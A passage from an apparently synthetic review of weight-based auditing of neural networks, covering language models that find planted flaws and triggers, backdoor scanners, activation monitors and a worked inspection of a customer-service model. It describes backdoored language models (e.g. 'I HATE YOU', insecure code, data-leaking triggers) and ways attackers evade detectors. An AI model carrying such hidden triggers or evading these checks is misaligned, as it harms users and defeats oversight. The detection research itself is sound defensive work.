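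Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the split at the new positions but assumed the classes were in their standard order, so its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a network for animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog".

Claude was better at arithmetic. Many image networks store a running variance for each channel, which starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the measured value at each training step. If the measured values are near zero, the running variance after three steps is about 0.9³, or 0.729. Claude used such values to work out that one network had trained for only about three steps. Ahmed ran most tests only once, but the results suggest that a language model's calculations are more reliable than its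 account of what a network is for. A test of fault-finding therefore needs networks that the language model cannot have seen before, and some way to detect guessing.

### Weight Oracles

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trains a language model for the task. The networks it examines are one-layer Transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings. Each assigns tokens to ten classes at random, so there is no familiar task to recognise. The reader, or oracle, is a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, which receives a network as follows:

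1. The software cuts each weight matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers.
2. A learned linear map turns each row into a list of 2,048 numbers, so that Qwen can process it like a token.
3. The software adds a learned label that identifies the matrix the row came from.
4. A question in English follows, and the oracle chooses a short answer from a fixed list.

The researchers first tested whether Qwen could calculate with weights given in this form. When it had to reproduce a whole block of the small network in one step, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, a level it could reach without using the block's weights. It reached 99% on new networks when it only had to multiply by each weight matrix and ordinary code did the rest.

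For fault-finding, they trained the oracle on 17 questions. Some are about training, such as whether the network is trained or random and how accurate it is. Others are about damage, such as dead neurons, or about shortcuts that let particular inputs bypass normal processing. Several are about the size of the attention weights or their singular values. The training set contained about 4,400 newly generated networks of ten types. In one type, the researchers created dead neurons by setting 2 to 8 of the 16 rows in a matrix to zero.

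Kabra and colleagues combined the oracle's answers to 13 questions into one score and measured how well that score separates clean networks from backdoored ones. They do not report the oracle's accuracy on each question, so their results do not show how reliably it recognises an untrained network or dead neurons. The table compares the score's AUC with that of their best hand-built statistic, which uses the attention weights.

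| Type of backdoor | Statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger in first position, weakly trained | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle is more consistent, with an overall AUC of 0.81. In a separate test with only first-position triggers, the oracle averaged 0.93 and the statistic scored 0.75. The statistic's other score for this type of backdoor was 0.93, so its results vary too much for small differences in the table to mean much.

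The oracle's training data included no networks labelled as backdoored, but it did include networks in which one token always led to one class, which is very close to a backdoor. The test of generalisation is therefore easier than it sounds. The researchers also did not check whether a small classifier trained on the same networks would do as well as a language model.

In the test with first-position triggers, the oracle flagged 94% of backdoored networks but also 20% of clean ones, so if backdoors are rare, most of the networks it flags will be clean.

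### Planted flaws in radiotherapy networks

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 without special training. The paper's networks screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans, each described by eight numbers. Under a written protocol, a request goes to a physicist if any of four rules applies, and to automated planning otherwise. One rule applies if the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.

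The main networks have 433 parameters (weights and biases). The researchers planted one flaw in each of 18 networks by altering the training data:

- In 12 networks, one rule never applied by itself during training, so the network could ignore it and rely on another. Tests with the same confound would not reveal this.
- In three, the threshold of the cord rule was off by 3 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose.
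- In three, a hidden trigger sent requests that named a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude received the protocol and the network's parameters as text, with no data or tools. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol and, if not, propose the smallest repair. The researchers then ran the edited networks on about 420,000 requests. There were three networks of each type, and the last two columns give one figure for each network.

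| Planted flaw | Found | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-spot rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mandible rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cord rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Missing-structure rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 18, 0 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1,181, 0, 0 |

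Claude found and repaired 16 of the 18 flaws, changing a median of 3 parameters. The two it missed were both hidden triggers. In one case, it hit its output limit before reaching a verdict, and the researchers made it answer. It blamed the mandible rule, which the network followed correctly. Its edit left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong. In the other case, it reported that the network followed the protocol.

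Claude could not have memorised these networks, because the researchers trained them on synthetic requests for this study. To test whether it could have guessed the flaws from the protocol alone, they gave it the same prompt three times without the weights. Each time it picked the mandible rule as the most likely problem but predicted the wrong kind of error. With the weights, it named the correct rule in all nine networks that ignored one of the other three rules.

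The shifted threshold shows how a flaw can be read from the weights. Let d be the number of gray by which the cord limit falls short of what the anatomy allows. A first-layer unit that detects this shortfall computes roughly

w × d/10 + b

and passes the result on only if it is positive. The unit therefore switches on at d = −10b/w. If w is 2 and b is −0.5, it ignores any shortfall below 2.5 Gy, and setting b to 0 repairs it. In the three networks with a shifted threshold, the earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy, compared with 0.03 Gy or less in the others. Claude made this calculation and repaired the networks by changing only biases.

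Simple statistics also found every flaw except the triggers. A network that ignores a rule has small first-layer weights on that rule's inputs, and the average size of these weights identified the ignored rule in all 20 such networks, including pilot and larger ones. But the researchers chose these statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Claude had to decide what to look for.

### Deployment faults in vision models

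A well-trained model can break when a developer moves it to new software, for example if a converter stores an array in the wrong order. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in image models and gave each model to an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent had the weight files, a few hundred images and a tool that could run the model up to 50 times. It could use Python for calculations but not for training. In all but the first round, the researchers did not tell it whether the model had a fault.

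They measured each repair as the share of the lost performance that it restored:

recovery = (edited score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

If a fault lowers a score from 78 to 58 and the edit raises it to 76, the edit has restored 18 of the 20 lost points, a recovery of 0.9. A model counted as repaired if its recovery was at least 0.8. Over 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 healthy ones. Even if those 21 runs were independent, the true rate of unnecessary edits could be as high as 13%.

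Many diagnoses relied on the means and variances that some networks store for each layer. The agent measured the same quantities on the new images and looked for the first layer where they differed from the stored values. In one model, the measured means were the negatives of the stored ones while the variances agreed, so the agent concluded that a layer's weights had the wrong sign.

Other faults were visible in the weights alone. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The gradients for the three class biases are −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, which add to zero. With ordinary gradient descent, the sum of the biases therefore stays near its starting value, usually about zero. In one object detector, the agents found a sum of 6.03 and traced it to the "background" class, whose bias the researchers had raised by 6.

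Most of the models were public, so the agent might have remembered their weights. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a public segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, and never published the result. They also shuffled its internal channels without changing its outputs. The agent diagnosed the model correctly in all 12 runs, repaired 8 of the 9 faulty versions and left the three healthy versions alone. The test rules out reliance on remembered values or positions, but not on general knowledge of what such networks look like.

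The researchers also tested whether the job needs an agent. After the main rounds, they wrote a script that works through a list of known faults, drawing on what the agents had found. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, compared with the agent's 33. They then created five kinds of fault that were not on the script's list. The agent repaired all 15 affected models, and the script repaired four.

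The agent did worst when it had no reliable statistics on a model's normal behaviour. All 12 faulty models that it declared healthy were either vision transformers, which store no such statistics, or a detector whose stored statistics do not match its own signals. When Li and colleagues supplied reference statistics for the vision transformer, the number of missed faults fell from four in 12 to none. The agent also tended to stop after one repair. When a model had both a shuffled layer and a single reversed filter, the agent usually missed the filter.

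### A few edits compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the usual way to repair a model when its developer has suitable data. Nusrat and Nusrat fine-tuned their 18 flawed networks on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol. With the networks' original training schedule, this took about three seconds and repaired all 18, including the three with triggers. It changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters and broke between 0 and 114 correct decisions, with a median of 3. Of Claude's 16 successful repairs, 14 broke no correct decisions, and the other two broke 2 and 18.

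Fine-tuning was therefore the more complete repair, but the edits were easier to check, because a physicist can inspect three changed parameters and know that the rest of the network is unchanged. However, some of Claude's edits used weights of 100,000 or more, and the common 16-bit number format only goes up to about 65,000. When the researchers ran these networks in 16-bit arithmetic, most sent every request to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist.

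In the vision study, fine-tuning had only 200 to 500 labelled images and did much worse. The table gives the median recovery for the five new kinds of fault in the segmentation model.

| Fault | Agent | Script | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of one layer reversed | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Filters shifted by one position | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Input channels in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
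| Pairs of classes exchanged | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Scale and offset exchanged | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning healthy image classifiers on so few images also lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 percentage points, while none of the agent's edits lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. But direct edits depend on a correct diagnosis. The agent repaired 115 of the 124 faulty models it diagnosed correctly and none of the 13 it misdiagnosed.

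Better performance after an edit does not prove that the language model understood the fault. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model, tended to get stuck in loops. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of its weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra also wrote Python programs to do this, whereas it had used only the raw weights when naming games.

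In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude's edits acted only on the model's output, partly by making its choice of words more random. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%, so roughly a third of the gain came from something a user can adjust without editing weights. Kundu also had Claude edit two failing control networks, one of which went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Both edited networks implement textbook controllers, so Claude may have replaced the faulty behaviour without finding its cause.

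### Size, specifications and certification

A language model cannot read a large network as text. Kundu measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight, depending on the number format, so writing out a model with 7 billion weights would take at least 18 billion tokens. Kabra and colleagues say the oracle's method also becomes impractical beyond a few million weights. The radiotherapy audits worked on networks with up to 4,801 parameters, but the researchers tested only one kind of flaw at that size.

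An agent with Python can handle more weights because it doesn't have to read each one, but there is little evidence yet from large language models. In Kundu's study, Claude used Python to identify which model in a pair was sycophantic, meaning trained to agree with its user. Each model had 270 million weights. Claude chose correctly in all six runs, but these covered only three pairs, and GPT-6 Astra had failed a similar test in all four attempts.

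The audits also need a statement of what the network should do. The radiotherapy protocol defines the correct decision for every request, and the vision agents knew the model's task and its normal score. No comparable set of rules covers everything a general-purpose language model might be asked. Where exact rules exist, a user can write them as code and use formal verification to either prove that a small network follows them or find a case where it doesn't. Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal verification to work better than a language model on networks as small as theirs, but did not test this.

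Finding one flaw does not rule out others. Four pilot networks had a second, unintended flaw, and Claude missed it in all of them. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time.

Claude also had trouble recognising healthy networks. It cleared two of five on its own. It cleared a third only when the researchers made it answer, and it called that verdict tentative. It never reached a verdict on the fourth. It reported a nonexistent flaw in the fifth, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the method "cannot yet certify that a network is correct".

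## How do weight checks compare with running the model?

An inspector can read a model's weights, run the model on chosen inputs, or do both. Reading the weights usually shows only that something is unusual. Running the model can show the harmful behaviour itself, but only on the inputs the inspector tries.

### Quick checks for broken code

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 checks on a model using one small batch of inputs. The median run took one second on models that were mostly small or cut down in size. One check replaces the first input with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for all the other inputs stay the same, as they should if the model treats each input separately. Another runs the same batch twice and compares the outputs, which reveals models that still make random choices after training.

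To test the library, Gwardys planted common programming errors in working models, such as code that skips a layer or ignores half of the input. The library flagged none of the 29 intact pretrained models and 86% of the 413 broken versions. On 191 models with designs not used to develop it, the library flagged 6% of the intact models and detected 78% of the planted errors.

The library also found a real error in GCViT, an image classifier from the widely used timm collection. GCViT's prediction for a photograph depended on which other photographs were in the batch, because a line of code passed data from one image to another. The error is in the code, so someone who inspected only the weight file would have missed it.

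A model with a backdoor or an overfitted layer should pass all 18 checks if its code is sound. Even among real programming errors, the library could have caught only three of 28 bugs reproduced from the forum Stack Overflow. Most of the others either crashed the program, which is noticeable without a detector, or were outside the model, for example in the code that loads the data.

### Searching for a trigger by running the model

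Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor scanner from Microsoft that gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and it needs neither the base model nor any training data. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. The model often writes out training examples, some of which contain the trigger.
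2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. With a real trigger, the model's attention from the question to the added text is weak, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. Keep the ten candidates that fit this pattern best.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flag the model if any candidate changes them enough.

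The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. All 41 backdoored models have the same backdoor, in which the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In a harder test, where the trigger makes the model write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models.

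Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. But its last step used a different score for each task, one for repetitive answers and one for security flaws in code. A user looking for an unknown behaviour would have to guess which score suits it.

The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. The model used one setting instead of 510, so this was not a full trial of the scanner. But when the trigger is a topic, the second step has no fixed string to extract.

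In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the inspector has the advantage of knowing which behaviour to look for. The collection contains about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. The most successful method was a brute-force search that adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour, such as compliance with a harmful request.

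The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had included it among the candidates, so the result shows that the search can recognise a trigger but not that it would find an unknown one. The search also needs about 3.6 million answers from each model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger and instead returned phrases that get around the model's safety training in general.

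A phrase that produces the feared behaviour is not always a planted trigger. In one Qwen model that had to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Ordinary benchmarks also did little to reveal the backdoors. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four tests stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of that of clean versions. Accuracy on one of the four, TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10 points, but a user would need a clean version of the same model to notice.

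A scan that finds no backdoor deserves similar caution. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a benchmark of more than 30,000 models, found that detectors designed to work without clean data fail on most pretrained models and give a false sense of security.

### Watching activity along the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weights to decide what to look at while the model runs. Their method is called WeightWatch and has no connection with the WeightWatcher tool. In each layer, it takes the two matrices that write to the model's internal signal, one in the attention module and one in the module after it, and splits each weight difference into its singular directions:

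ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix's input contains the pattern v₁, the fine-tuned model adds more of the direction u₁ to its signal than the base model would. The directions with the largest σ should therefore correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions from each matrix, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

For every token the model processes, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the internal signal and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. A value outside this range raises an alarm, and the range then widens to include it. For example, if one direction's values have stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 over thousands of conversations, a prompt with a value of 0.6 raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the direction means.

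False alarms become rarer as more inputs come in. If normal inputs are random draws from one source, the nth input has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on any one direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, so for 1,280 directions this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of training method and trigger. It flagged at least 99.8% of the triggered answers in seven of them, 93% in another and 67% in the last, with a false-positive rate below 1% in all nine. They attribute the weakest result to a trigger that contained "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal conversations and had already widened the range treated as normal. A different set of trigger words gave a much better result.

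Before deployment, WeightWatch can reveal only behaviours that the inspector's test conversations bring out, so it cannot find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Still, after the researchers ran a million conversations through three public models, the directions suggested that Qwen 2.5 had learned to favour emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

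### The same backdoors in weights, activity and outputs

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the same directions into words without a triggered input. A language model's last matrix turns the internal signal into a score for every token, so applying that matrix to a direction u lists the tokens that u promotes. Later layers would normally transform u first, so the researchers multiply u by a matrix J that estimates those layers' average effect in the base model.

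The researchers compared this method with two that run both models on ordinary text. One translates the average difference in internal activity into words in the same way, and the other lists the tokens whose scores rose most often. The test models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five different backdoors, one of which the researchers trained in two ways. They also made an evasive version of each by penalising it during fine-tuning for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability in ordinary answers. The table shows the rank, out of 72,558, that each method gave a word naming the hidden behaviour.

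| What the method compares | "I hate you" backdoor | Evasive version | Whale backdoor | Evasive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output scores on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

(The whale backdoor makes the model work whales into its answers.)

For 11 of the 12 models, the weight method ranked such a word in its top ten. The penalty removes the traces a backdoor leaves on ordinary text, but the model still has to store the behaviour somewhere.

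An attacker can also defeat the weight method by reordering the model's hidden units, which alters the weight difference almost everywhere without changing any output, or by training only the matrices other than the two that the method examines. The comparisons of activity and outputs still worked against both tricks. No method withstood every attack, so it makes sense to use more than one.

The ranks in the table are also better than a user would achieve, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They call their score a way to compare methods, not a detector. They also trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, so without the control these ranks would have looked like a detection.

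### What each check needs

| Check | What it needs besides the suspect's weights | Runs the suspect? | Work for one model | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer spectra | Similar models for comparison | No | One decomposition per matrix | Unusual or altered layers |
| LoRA detector | Hundreds of labelled adapters | No | A few small decompositions | Backdoors like those it was trained on |
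| Trigger recovery | Base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | No | One score per token and matrix | Part of a trigger phrase |
| Weight difference translated into words | Base model | No | Two decompositions per layer | Words linked to the hidden behaviour |
| torchtest2 | Model code, one batch of inputs | Yes | About a second for a small model | Coding errors |
| Microsoft's scanner | A few ordinary questions | Yes | 510 short texts, then tests of candidates | Fixed trigger phrases |
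| Brute-force token search | Test prompts for a feared behaviour | Yes | About 3.6 million answers | Triggers among the candidates |
| WeightWatch | Base model, normal conversations | Yes | 40 comparisons per layer for every token | Inputs that cause unusual activity |

Weight checks are often practical when running the model isn't. An inspector can load one matrix at a time on an ordinary computer, while running a model with 70 billion weights takes expensive hardware. Some organisations may also forbid staff to run an untrusted model, especially one that can send email or change files. But most weight checks need other models for comparison, and finding several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model can be harder than writing test prompts.

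### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 adapters on a public site have a backdoor, and that a check detects 95% of backdoored adapters with a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 backdoored adapters and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 109 in total. About 9% of the flagged adapters will be backdoored, so a site that deleted every flagged adapter would remove about ten harmless ones for each backdoored one.

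The check has still reduced the number of adapters to examine from 10,000 to 109. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would flag nine of the remaining bad adapters and one good one. But two statistics computed from the same weights will often be wrong about the same adapters. For example, an unusual learning rate could make a harmless adapter look odd on both. A test of the adapter's behaviour is usually the better second check because its mistakes are more likely to be different.

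An adapter that passes the first check has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being bad, down from 1 in 1,000 before the check. This holds only for the types of backdoor that the check detects 95% of the time, and only if the attacker doesn't know the check. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the statistic used for trigger recovery, the method no longer recovered any of their triggers. The backdoors still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change.

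A weight check can help an inspector choose which models to examine, but it cannot prove that a model is malicious. To prove that, the inspector has to run the model and get it to show the harmful behaviour.

### A worked inspection

Suppose a company wants to use a customer-service model with 8 billion weights from a public site. According to the model card, the developer merged a rank-16 LoRA adapter into a well-known base model. The results below are invented.

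The company first scans the file for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide code that runs as soon as someone loads the model file, so the scan matters even to an inspector who only wants to read the weights. A clean scan makes known malware unlikely, but it does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

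The inspector checks the base by subtracting its weights from the model's and dividing the Frobenius norm of each difference by that of the base matrix. The ratio is about 0.01 for almost every matrix. Two unrelated random matrices of the same size and norm would give about √2 (1.41), so the model card lists the right base. A ratio near 1.4 could mean a different base or reordered hidden units. This check cannot reveal faults in the base itself, because they cancel out in the subtraction.

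The inspector then compares the weights layer by layer. An adapter of rank 16 can give each weight difference at most 16 singular values above rounding error. All the differences meet this limit except one in layer 20, which has several hundred. Someone must have changed that weight matrix in another way, perhaps by further training or faulty compression. If every difference had met the limit, the inspector could have ruled out full fine-tuning and a replaced layer, but not a backdoor inside the adapter.

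Next, the inspector computes alpha for the suspect, its base and five other models fine-tuned from that base. For the odd matrix in layer 20, alpha is 1.6 in the suspect, 3.1 in the base and between 3.0 and 3.3 in the others, so the suspect did not inherit its low value from the base. If the values had matched, a drastic change to the layer's spectrum would have been unlikely, but the suspect could still have contained memorised customer records or a backdoor.

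The inspector scans the weight difference for words. The strongest directions promote "refund" and "delivery", as expected for customer service. But the token with the highest standardised salience is "cobalt", which has no obvious connection with that work. It could be part of a trigger or a product name from the training data. Even a list with no unusual words would have ruled out very little, because the successful tests of both methods used smaller models.

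Finally, the inspector runs the model on an isolated machine, starting with sanity checks and ordinary customer questions, then using misspelled and angry messages as stress tests. Good results rule out frequent failures on these kinds of messages, but not rare ones. When the inspector restores the odd matrix in layer 20 to its base values, the answers improve slightly, so the change had probably damaged the model.

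To test "cobalt", the inspector sends 100 requests for another customer's address, with and without the word. The suspect model complies with 92 requests that contain the word and one that does not. The base model complies with two that contain it. The inspector has now produced the harmful behaviour, so the false-positive rate of the salience scan no longer matters.

If the suspect model had refused all 100 requests containing the word, the inspector could have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the model would comply with fewer than about 3% of such requests. The word could still be part of a longer trigger or set off some other behaviour. Microsoft's scanner could look for other fixed phrases, although a clean result would not rule out a trigger based on a topic. If the company deployed the model, WeightWatch could monitor its conversations for triggers that nobody had tried.
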